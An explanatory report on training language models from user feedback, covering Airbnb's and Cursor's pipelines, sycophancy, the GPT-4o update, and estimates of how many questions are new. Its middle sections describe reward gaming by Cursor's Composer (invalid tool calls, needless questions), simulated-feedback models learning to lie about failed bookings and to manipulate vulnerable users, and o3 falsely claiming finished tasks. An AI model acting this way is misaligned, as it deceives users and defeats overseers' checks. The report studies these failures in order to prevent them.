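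The method also adapts quickly to an individual user. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, 50 exchanges were enough for a model judge to prefer the trained model over the original more than 85% of the time. When the simulated user reversed its preferences, the model adapted to the new ones. Unrelated replies had almost no effect because they barely changed the probabilities of the original tokens.

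This makes the method promising for style and instructions but risky for facts. A model may assign a higher probability to a user's false claim after processing it, and training would then push future answers towards that claim. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from deliberate manipulation.

A related method first turns experience into written lessons. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had models play two simple text games, write down what they learned, and add those lessons to the prompt. Scores rose, then levelled off as the lessons filled the available space. The researchers then trained the model to respond as it would with the lessons in its prompt, which raised scores further and made room for new lessons. Games with clear outcomes are much easier to learn from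 than customer service, so this is only early evidence.

### A production loop at Airbnb

Support staff know the rules that customers usually don't. *Agent-in-the-Loop*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Airbnb, describes a system that collects corrections from staff as they work. A language model drafts two replies to each customer. The staff member chooses the better one, records whether they used it and why, rates the documents it was based on, and reports any missing information. At the railway, a clerk might report that the search had missed the rule about children under six.

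Reviewers and a model then look for contradictions, such as when a staff member prefers one draft but sends the customer something quite different. Airbnb uses the remaining data to train the parts of the system that find documents, rank them and write replies. Each update now takes weeks, compared with three months under the previous process, in which people labelled saved conversations in spreadsheets and other tools.

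The pilot involved 40 staff members and more than 5,000 cases. Each person labelled about 11 cases a day, so if all 40 worked every day, they could label 5,000 in about 12 working days. The table compares the original system with versions trained on the old kind of labels and on the new kind.

| Measure | Original | Old labels | Labels from live work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of relevant documents in the top 75 results | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
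| Share of the top 8 results that were relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the sources people cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Training on the old labels produced about 60% of the gain in helpfulness and just over half the gain in correctness, which means much of the improvement did not depend on using the new labels. The test cases also came from the new labelling system, which may have favoured the model trained on its data. Speed is the stronger argument for live labelling, because corrections reach the model while they are still relevant.

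Training on the replies staff preferred raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but reduced the citation score from 0.123 to 0.109. Training only on the preferred replies that staff had actually used raised helpfulness less, to 0.718, but increased the citation score to 0.137. Staff could label most things as reliably after a conversation as during it, but their reports of missing information were more reliable when made immediately (76.5% agreement, compared with 63.9% afterwards). Mixing old data with new worked better than training on new data alone, even for recent cases.

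### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor updates Composer, a model that carries out programming tasks, more quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company can release a new checkpoint, or saved version of the weights, about every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and releases it if it finds no significant decline.

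Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. It reports that the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and waiting time fell by 10.3%. It published no sample sizes or margins of error. Even if the figures are accurate, code that stays in a project may contain faults that nobody has noticed.

Training also produced reward gaming, where a model raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Composer calls tools to do things like read files, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so these calls could never earn a negative reward. Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor stopped this by counting those calls as failures.

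The other case involved Composer's questions to the user. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. For example, if a good edit earned 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0 (invented numbers), an edit with a 30% chance of being good would have an expected reward of −0.4. Asking a question would score better, even if the request were already clear. Cursor's monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer edits, and Cursor changed the reward function until the rate stabilised.

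Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in real use than in a simulation, because users object when the work isn't done. That is plausible for missing edits, which users notice at once, but less so for mistakes they can't see.

### Checks before and after release

A regression test checks that a new version still correctly answers the questions the old version got right. The railway should keep a list of questions with known answers, including those behind every error it has fixed and a broad sample from other subjects. If a new version breaks 1% of answers, a random set of 300 questions has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one broken answer. Because the model can answer the same question differently each time, the railway should ask each one several times.

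The tests should run both with and without the stored answers. Otherwise, a stored reply about five-year-olds could pass the test while the model still gave the wrong fare. Once the model passes without the stored reply, an employee can delete it.

Tests cover only what somebody thought to include, so a company can also use a staged rollout, in which a small share of users gets the new version first. This works much better for large services. Suppose users press thumbs-down on 0.17% of answers, as in the earlier invented example, and a company gives the new version 1% of its traffic. A service with 2.5 billion messages a day would get about 42,500 thumbs-downs a day from the new version, enough to spot a small change, while the railway, with 5,000 queries a day, would get one about every 12 days. The railway would learn more by having raters check a few hundred of the new version's answers.

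If something goes wrong, the company can roll back to the previous version. To do this reliably, it has to save the weights, system prompt, documents and stored answers together, since a new prompt may not work well with old weights. It also has to remove any bad examples from the training data, or the next version may learn the same mistake.

Frequent releases make it harder to decide how far to roll back. If users take a week to discover a fault in their code, Cursor could have released more than 30 checkpoints by then, each trained on users' reactions to the one before.

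## How training on user feedback goes wrong

Users reward what they can see and like in an answer. A parent who asks a railway's chatbot about fares can tell whether the reply was quick and friendly, but usually can't tell whether it followed the current fare rules. If friendly wrong answers get more thumbs-up than blunt correct ones, training on those ratings will make them more common.

People can also like an answer that does them no good. Lee (2026), in Prism Agenda's *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes an experiment with 2,405 people published in *Science*. After one conversation with a flattering model, people were more certain they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted the model more and wanted to use it again, so their ratings would not have revealed the harm. *Position* (2026) makes a similar point about training data, that echoing a user's beliefs tends to score well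 in short-term evaluations.

### How training amplifies a small preference

Suppose a company adds users' thumbs, with a weight *w*, to a main reward for correct and useful answers:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{main}} + w\,r_{\text{thumbs}}$$

In an invented example, flattery lowers the main reward by 0.3 and raises the thumbs reward by 0.5. If the thumbs reward has weight *w*, the total reward changes by −0.3 + 0.5*w*, so flattery raises the total when *w* exceeds 0.6.

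How far the model then shifts depends on β, the price of drifting from the starting model in RLHF. The probabilities that maximise the RLHF objective are

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If one answer's reward is Δ higher than another's, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by up to *e*^(Δ/β). Suppose every answer is either flattering or plain, 10% of the starting model's answers are flattering, and β is 0.1.

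| Weight on thumbs | Change in total reward from flattery | Flattering answers after full training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0.6% |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | 3.9% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.8 | +0.1 | 23% |
| 1.0 | +0.2 | 45% |
| 1.2 | +0.3 | 69% |

When thumbs ratings have a weight of 1, an advantage of 0.2 raises flattery from an occasional habit to almost half of all answers. At a weight of 0.4, which is below the threshold, flattery still scores lower overall, but the model flatters about seven times as often as it would without the ratings.

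Limiting the weight is therefore a sensible remedy, but the right limit depends on the question. If praising a user's bad poem lowers the main reward by only 0.1, flattery gets the higher total reward at any weight above 0.2. A limit that works for fare questions could be far too high for poems.

**Over-optimisation.** Early in training, the reward and the quality of the answers usually rise together. Later, as the model learns to give answers that the reward model scores too highly, the reward can keep rising while quality falls. Suppose four successive versions of the railway's model earn average rewards of 1.0, 1.4, 1.7 and 1.9, and clerks judge 80%, 84%, 83% and 76% of their answers correct (invented figures). The railway should release the second version, although the fourth earns the highest reward.

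The early sign is that the reward rises without a matching rise in scores on a held-out test, a set of questions the company never uses for training. Someone or something other than the reward model has to score the test, because the reward model would repeat its own errors. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a formal argument that optimising a learned reward can amplify biases in the preference data.

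### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The company watched early use over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

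OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small adjustments separately and then combining them. This one changed the use of user feedback, memory (notes saved from earlier conversations) and the freshness of the training data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. It believed that the changes had together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had likely amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company's shorter first report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

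Neither report gives the weight on the thumbs reward or describes retraining the model without it. The explanation fits the arithmetic above, since adding a second reward can allow a habit that the first was suppressing. But OpenAI did not publish an experiment that would confirm the explanation.

The model generally did well on OpenAI's fixed test sets, including those for behaviour. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy internally and was researching related problems, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

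OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because the numbers were favourable and users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a weak check on this update because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If training on thumbs ratings had taught the model to please people, the flattery would have looked like an improvement in a test that counted the same ratings.

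OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and A/B results were good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations.

In its first report, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction but did not explain how it would measure this. One way is to ask users for a delayed rating. In the invented example, suppose half of the thumbs reward comes from a rating a month later, on which flattery loses 0.2. The average gain from flattery then falls from 0.5 to 0.15, and the weight at which flattery wins rises from 0.6 to 2. But a delayed rating helps only if the user has discovered the problem by then. A person who never hears the other side of a quarrel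 may still be grateful for the flattery a month later.

### Sycophancy from other parts of training

Removing the thumbs reward would not remove all sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. They challenged the models' correct answers to maths and medical questions, checked whether the models adopted a user's stated opinions, and measured how far the models protected a user's self-image when giving advice. The table shows scores on the self-image test, where higher means more sycophantic.

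| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Most of the increase in sycophancy came from supervised fine-tuning. Across all three tests and all three models, the fine-tuned versions already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

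Olmo 3 had the one large late increase. Its agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% after preference training, during a stage that rewards answers a program can check. On the test with challenges, all three base models backed down more often than their fine-tuned versions, so imitating good examples can also reduce sycophancy.

These findings weaken the common claim that human preferences are the main source of sycophancy. They don't rule out that the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings made GPT-4o more sycophantic, because none of the three models was updated with a new reward from live users, as GPT-4o was. Earlier evidence on base models is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* notes that one study found sycophancy in models before any training on human preferences, while a later test on OpenAI's base models did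 not.

A company can also cause the problem by giving its model a friendly personality. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training models to sound warmer raised their error rate on ordinary questions by 7.6 percentage points, and by 11.0 points when the user stated a belief. A railway company that wants a friendly assistant therefore needs to test whether the friendliness makes it less accurate, even if nobody trains it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

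### Sycophancy in later models

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, directly against sycophancy. It scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward. On a fixed set of messages, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the following results:

| Model | Sycophancy score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 |
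| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 |

In early tests on live traffic, the fast version gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o did for free users and 75% less often for paying users. These are large improvements, but a model trained to lower its score on one measure of sycophancy should also do well on a similar measure. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, acknowledges that reducing blatant flattery is a real gain but raises the concern that training against it will eventually produce flattery that users don't notice.

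Outside tests offer some reassurance. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI has retired GPT-4o and that the non-profit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to encourage delusions or dependence. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London also found GPT-5.2 safer than GPT-4o.

OpenAI later added a test for emotional reliance on the model, introduced in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025). In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among users under 18. OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, so these results can't be added to the table above.

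The wider industry has not solved sycophancy. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown. БНТ Новини's *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим* describes a German test in which chatbots objected to nine out of ten of the 192 questions that sought approval for manipulative or selfish behaviour. But the chatbots were at least a year old, and each conversation was only one question long. The same article notes that Google's newest Gemini model still misses the company's own target for sycophancy.

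### Models that learn whom to manipulate

A model can behave well on average and still behave badly towards a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed how this can happen. The models it used are now out of date, so the results are best read as a demonstration of the mechanism.

The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all of their settings. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones from the updated model and repeated the process. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

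In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The simulated user couldn't see the failure and tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users described temptations such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage these temptations because users rewarded encouragement.

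The researchers then changed that second setting so that only 2% of users rewarded encouragement and the rest rewarded responsible advice. If the model had to treat everyone alike, responsible advice would earn far higher ratings overall. But each conversation included background about the user, and for the 2% it suggested a gullible or dependent person. The model learned to encourage those users and give the others responsible advice, which earned good ratings from both groups. It also learned to do this when the background did not describe the users as gullible.

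Such behaviour is hard to find by random checking. If 1% of a service's conversations are about temptations and 2% of those involve a susceptible user, the model misbehaves in one conversation in 5,000. A random check of 1,000 conversations would have only an 18% chance of including at least one.

**Tests and filters.** Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no change after training, and never did when only 2% of users were susceptible. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model discouraged the user from travelling instead of lying, which is harder to detect.

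The researchers recommend closely inspecting flagged conversations from the training data, which only the company can do, because a public test may lack the cues that trigger the behaviour. All the users in the experiments were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that some were unrealistic. They did find similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights.

A newer model, OpenAI's o3, made false claims much like those in the booking task. According to the GPT-5 system card, it sometimes claimed to have finished tasks it had not finished. OpenAI does not attribute these claims to training on user feedback. It explains in the card that a model can learn to deceive during reinforcement learning if a grader misses a trick and gives it a high reward.

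OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 tasks that it could not complete, some with disabled tools, and rewarded it for admitting this. In a test with broken web-browsing tools, the model gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, compared with 61% for o3. When the question referred to a missing image, the rates were 9% and 87%. The training uses an outcome check. Whoever sets the task knows that the tool is broken, so a false claim of success earns no reward. However, the tests resemble the training tasks, so the results may be weaker for kinds of failure that OpenAI did not include in training.

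### Polite thanks and the lessons they teach

Frequent updates can turn a few misread reactions into a lasting fault. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this in 127 simulated runs, the longest lasting a year. Two very small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, attempted 30 tasks a day. Each night they trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Training changed only a small set of added weights.

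Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop. The smaller model started at about 13 out of 100 on a test of shopping requests it had not been trained on. The table gives average scores for different judges. The rows come from several experiments, and the two feedback readers faced more realistic simulated shoppers than the self-judging models did.

| Who chose the attempts to learn from | Day 14 | Later |
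|---|---|---|
| The shop's true score | 63 | 62 on day 60 |
| The model itself | 27 | Not tested |
| The model itself, after reading the user's words | 23 | 5 after a year, in separate runs |
| A separate model reading the user's reaction | 23 | Not tested |
| An improved version of that reader | 45 | 15 on day 60 |

The models that judged themselves improved at first and then declined. In the 14-day experiment, those that worked without the user's words averaged 55 on day 7. A company that tested once, after a week, would have thought the method worked, because the decline appeared in the held-out exam on later days.

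Training can go wrong when the feedback reader mistakes politeness for satisfaction. In one attempt, a shopper asked for men's loafers and the model bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The feedback reader gave this reaction the top score, so the model trained on a failed attempt. In three of the five runs with this reader, the model trained on such farewells on the first night, its score fell to between 0 and 3 the next day, and it never recovered.

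The improved reader first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and ignored it if not. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, but the fifth collapsed after learning from one farewell on the first night. The other four declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though few of the attempts they learned from were failures. They learned from about two attempts a day, a tenth as many as the runs that used the true score. Kongsilp does not know whether this caused the decline.

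**Users can't see some failures.** Kongsilp also used τ²-bench, whose simulated customers can't see the company's records. They often thanked the agent sincerely after it had used the wrong payment method, broken a rule or missed a detail. The feedback reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but the agent had failed in 80% of the accepted conversations.

Bayes' rule shows why a better reader would not help:

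$$P(\text{failed} \mid \text{thanks}) = \frac{P(\text{thanks} \mid \text{failed})\,P(\text{failed})}{P(\text{thanks})}$$

If customers are equally likely to thank the agent after a success and after a failure, the share of failures among the thanked conversations equals the agent's overall failure rate. An agent that fails 80% of the time is then trained on data that is 80% failures, compared with 10% for an agent that fails 10% of the time, so the training would do less harm to a stronger model.

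Over 30 days, the larger model's exam score fell from 23% to 4% when it learned from customers' reactions. The score also fell, to 13%, when the model learned only from true successes. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. About three-quarters of the true successes concerned airline bookings, and the model got worse at the other two subjects. Scoring each subject separately would reveal this. A more even mix of training examples might prevent it, but Kongsilp did not test that.

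**Runs with a higher share of failed lessons usually ended with lower final exam scores.** Kongsilp compared the two across 97 of the 14-day WebShop runs and found a Spearman correlation of −0.81. This measure compares rankings and ranges from −1 to 1. Without the runs that used the true score, the correlation was −0.61.

The correlation exists partly because a model that has already collapsed can produce only failures to learn from. The first night is a better test because every run started at about the same level. Among 20 runs with a feedback reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, one never learned anything and ended at 6, and the remaining 12 ended at 28 or higher.

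This is one author's work on tiny models and simulated users, and he designed the WebShop shoppers himself. The WebShop models mostly learned to complete a purchase. They did so on 19% of exam tasks before training and 99% after two weeks of learning from the true score, but the products they bought were no better suited to the request. A large model that already knows how to finish a task might not collapse after one bad lesson.

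Kongsilp recommends learning from a user's verdict only when the user could check the result, ignoring unclear reactions, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. He also suggests using later actions, such as returns and cancellations, because people don't return products to be polite. The railway could link refund claims to the conversations that led to them. But a parent who never learns that the child's ticket was unnecessary won't claim a refund.

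## Estimating how many questions are new

A correction to one answer is useful only if somebody asks about the same thing again. Coverage depends only on the questions people ask, so corrections might keep up even though the number of possible questions is unlimited, since anyone can make a new one by adding another condition to an old one. At 5,000 queries a day, the railway's assistant receives about 1.8 million a year, a tiny fraction of the ten billion possible questions in the earlier example.

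To threaten coverage, most of the questions people ask would have to be new. A company can check this in its own logs.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out a method for this kind of problem while breaking German ciphers during the Second World War. It estimates the chance that the next item will be of a kind nobody has seen yet. If *N* is the number of questions in the log and *n*₁ is the number that appear exactly once, then

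$$P(\text{next question is new}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

To see why, imagine taking a random question out of the log and treating it as the next to arrive. It looks new only if nothing left in the log matches it, which means it was asked only once. Suppose a log of ten questions has four about children's fares, three about luggage, and one each about dogs, bicycles and a lost umbrella. Three of the ten were asked only once, so the chance that the eleventh question is new is about 30%.

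In an invented log of 1,000,000 questions, 600,000 wordings appear once, so an estimated 60% of new questions will have a wording the railway has never seen. If software groups the same log by meaning and only 50,000 groups contain a single question, an estimated 5% of new questions will have a meaning the railway has never seen.

Chance has little effect on estimates from a log this size. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, cite proofs that the error shrinks roughly as 1/√*N*, however common or rare the items are. But the method relies on the next question coming from the same mixture as the old ones, so a strike or a new timetable can make the estimate badly wrong. It also doesn't estimate how many different questions remain. The 5% could be spread over a million unasked questions or a trillion without changing the coverage.

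### Who decides what counts as the same question

The fall from 60% to 5% comes entirely from the grouping. Grouping usually relies on an embedding model and a cutoff on cosine similarity, a score that is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Biton and Friedman (2026), in *From Exact Hits to Close Enough*, used three cutoffs: 0.88 for near-duplicates, 0.75 for questions with the same meaning and 0.60 for questions on the same broad topic. They also found cases where one question matched two others that did not match each other. A log with such cases has no single correct division into groups, so the number of one-offs depends on the method.

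A loose similarity cutoff underestimates how many questions are new because it matches questions that need different answers, while a strict one overestimates the number by missing true duplicates. *TweakLLM* (Cheema, Aamir and colleagues, 2025) tested matching on pairs of Quora questions that people had labelled as duplicates or not. At a cutoff of 0.70, about 10% of the software's matches were wrong. At 0.97, one version of the software was still wrong 3% of the time and found only about a fifth of the true duplicates.

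How questions should be grouped also depends on how wrong answers are fixed. Questions about a five-year-old and a seven-year-old need separate stored answers, but one corrected document is enough to answer both.

An employee can check the software's grouping by hand. Suppose 20% of the railway's questions look like one-offs. The employee reads 300 of these and finds that existing rules answer 225. The remaining quarter need something the railway has never written down, which is 5% of all questions (between about 4% and 6%, allowing for chance).

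### How much the most common questions cover

The long tail is the very many questions that are each asked rarely. A standard model of it makes a question's frequency proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the tenth most common question arrives a tenth as often as the most common one. If there are *M* questions and the company corrects the top *n*, the share of traffic it covers is

$$\frac{H_n}{H_M}, \qquad H_n = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1n \approx \ln n + 0.577$$

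With a billion questions, *H_M* is about 21.3. For the top 10,000, *H_n* is about 9.8, so they cover 46% of traffic. The top million cover 68%. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions corrected adds about 11 percentage points, because it adds ln 10, or 2.3, to the numerator. To go from 68% to 89%, the company would have to correct another 99 million questions.

These results depend heavily on how steeply a question's frequency falls with its rank. The table shows the same calculation with frequency proportional to 1/rank^*s*, where a larger *s* means that common questions make up a larger share of those asked.

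| Questions corrected, out of a billion | *s* = 0.8 | *s* = 1 | *s* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 24% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| 1,000,000 | 24% | 68% | 96% |
| 100,000,000 | 63% | 89% | 99% |

A company that assumes *s* is 1 could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate how much its first 10,000 corrections will help. It needs to fit the curve to its own traffic.

Whether rare questions are worth correcting depends on the volume of traffic. With *s* at 1 and 2.5 billion messages a day, the 10,000th most common question arrives about 11,700 times a day, and the billionth arrives every eight or nine days. A service with the same curve and 5,000 queries a day would see the 10,000th question once every 43 days. If a fix needs 250 recurrences to be worth making, as in the earlier example, that would take 29 years. A real railway has far fewer than a billion distinct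 questions, so its common ones would cover a larger share of its traffic.

All these sums assume that each correction helps with one question only. Any carry-over to related questions would raise coverage.

### New searches at Google

The best-known figure comes from Google's guide to its search engine, which puts the share of searches each day that are new at 15%. The figure used to be higher. Search Engine Roundtable's *A Quarter of Google Searches Are Never Seen Before* (2007) quotes Udi Manber, a Google vice-president, as putting it at 20–25%. Google changed it to 15% in 2013 and was still using that number in 2022 (Search Engine Roundtable, 2022).

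Ahrefs estimates that Google receives 13.7 billion searches a day. If 15% are new, as Google says, that is about 2 billion new searches daily, and the other 85% repeat earlier ones. Google doesn't define "new" alongside the 15% figure. If it compares exact wordings, the share of searches with a new meaning must be lower.

If people drew their searches from a fixed list, the share of new searches would shrink as Google's records grew. A steady 15% suggests that the list keeps growing, with new names, products and events. Google may also have been repeating an old, rounded number.

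### Repetition in chat logs

Questions to chatbots are longer and more varied than searches. Cheema and colleagues loaded half of each of the LMSYS and WildChat collections into a database, then searched it for a close match to each remaining question. They found a match with a similarity above 0.8 for 68% of the questions from LMSYS and 40% of those from WildChat. By that standard, 32% and 60% were new.

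A similarity of 0.8 is weak evidence that two questions need the same answer. Cheema and colleagues concluded that only near-exact matches and fixed templates are safe to reuse. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) reports a similar match rate on LMSYS data, about 60%, with an average similarity of 0.81. When the software accepted a match for every question, however poor, the average was still 0.69, so the scores of good and bad matches are evidently close.

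*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) uses a stricter test on 197,217 single-question conversations recorded on Chatbot Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates shrank the data by an average of 20%, which is enough to set limits on a Good-Turing estimate. Out of 100 prompts, 80 distinct ones remain, and at most 20 of those had copies. Between 60 and 80 prompts therefore occurred only once, so the estimated chance that the next prompt is new is between 60% and 80%.

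Repetition also declined quickly. Only 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% including near matches with a similarity above 0.95. The study had only part of the site's traffic, so it must have missed some repeats. Arena prompts are also a poor guide to what railway passengers ask, because many Arena visitors come to test models.

OpenAI's 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT sorts messages by subject and purpose, so it doesn't measure how often people repeat the same question. Two people who want help with an email have the same purpose but need different answers.

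A semantic cache stores old answers and reuses them when a new question seems to mean the same thing as an earlier one. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, tested caches that had to keep wrong reused answers below a set share of all queries. With a limit of 1%, their system reused answers for 6.9% of the queries in a web search log and 25.5% of a set of chat prompts. A cache with a fixed similarity cutoff of 0.97 reused answers for 23% of the search queries but broke the limit.

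The 6.9% understates the share of searches that repeat, because the cache also sends a repeated question to the model when the match is too uncertain. An earlier system, vCache, reused stored answers for 3.5% of the same searches. With perfect knowledge of which matches were right, setting one threshold for each stored answer would have allowed at least four times as many. Stored answers could therefore have been safely reused for at least 14% of searches, but the software couldn't reliably identify which ones.

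Checking matches more carefully recovers some of these. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) describes a cache that uses a language model to check likely paraphrases of questions with curated answers, then stores the matches the model approves. This more than doubled the share of chat prompts that received a curated answer and nearly quadrupled the share of searches that did. It is a cheap way for a company that pays people to write answers to reuse each one more often.

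Articles about caching often say that about a third of queries are repeats. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) gives 33% for both web searches and chat logs, but its sources for the search figure date from 2001 to 2003. *MeanCache* (2024) found that, on average, 31% of a ChatGPT user's queries closely resembled that user's earlier ones. Its 20 participants were professors and graduate students, who may not be typical users.

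The repetition rate also counts questions that the same person asks twice, though correcting the answers to those questions may never help anyone else. In tests on tutoring conversations, *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving* (2026) found that 54% to 88% of reused answers came from earlier in the same conversation.

### What long agent tasks do to repetition

Some very high repetition figures count text that the software resends rather than questions that users repeat. When a user sends a new message, the software normally sends the model the whole conversation again. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measured this in 5,000 WildChat conversations and found that 80% of the tokens repeated earlier text. The share was 22% in conversations of two to four turns and over 91% in those of 20 to 49 turns.

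Agents repeat even more text. Servers save intermediate calculations to avoid processing the same text twice. *SMetric* (2026) reports that agents in two production systems reused over 80% of these calculations, and that instructions shared by every session accounted for 18–20% of the reuse. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (2025) found little reuse between different users at a large cloud provider.

Meanwhile, the tasks become less alike. *A Flat KV Cache Storage Architecture for LLM Serving* (2026) describes agents that add retrieved files and command results to the input at every turn, increasing it by tens of thousands of tokens each time. Thousands of programmers may type "fix the failing test", but the right action for each depends on code that only that programmer has. Someone counting only opening messages would treat these requests as repeats, even though a stored answer to one would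 be useless for the others.

Longer tasks are also more likely to include something new. If each of 20 steps has a 90% chance of resembling something the company has already corrected, and the steps are independent, the chance that all 20 do is only 12% (0.9²⁰).

An agent's work can be routine even when users' requests are new, which is a reason to correct steps instead of whole tasks. *SemanticALLI* (2026) describes a data-analysis agent in which saving the results of one internal step removed 79% of the model calls for that step, partly because the agent kept using the same templates.

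### Facts that appear once in training

The Good-Turing estimate also appears in a theory of why language models state falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala considered arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch. If many of these facts appear only once in the training data, the Good-Turing argument implies that many others don't appear at all.

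A base model learns to match the distribution of text, so it should produce statements about unfamiliar lunches roughly as often as people do. But it cannot distinguish true ones from false ones, and there are vastly more false ones, so most of its statements will be wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%, a base model's error rate on arbitrary facts satisfies

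$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in training, divided by *N*. |*E_c*| is the number of possible wrong answers to question *c*, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from calibrated.

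Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This approximation is good only with a lot of data. With δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18.9% for a billion examples but only 7.7% for a million.

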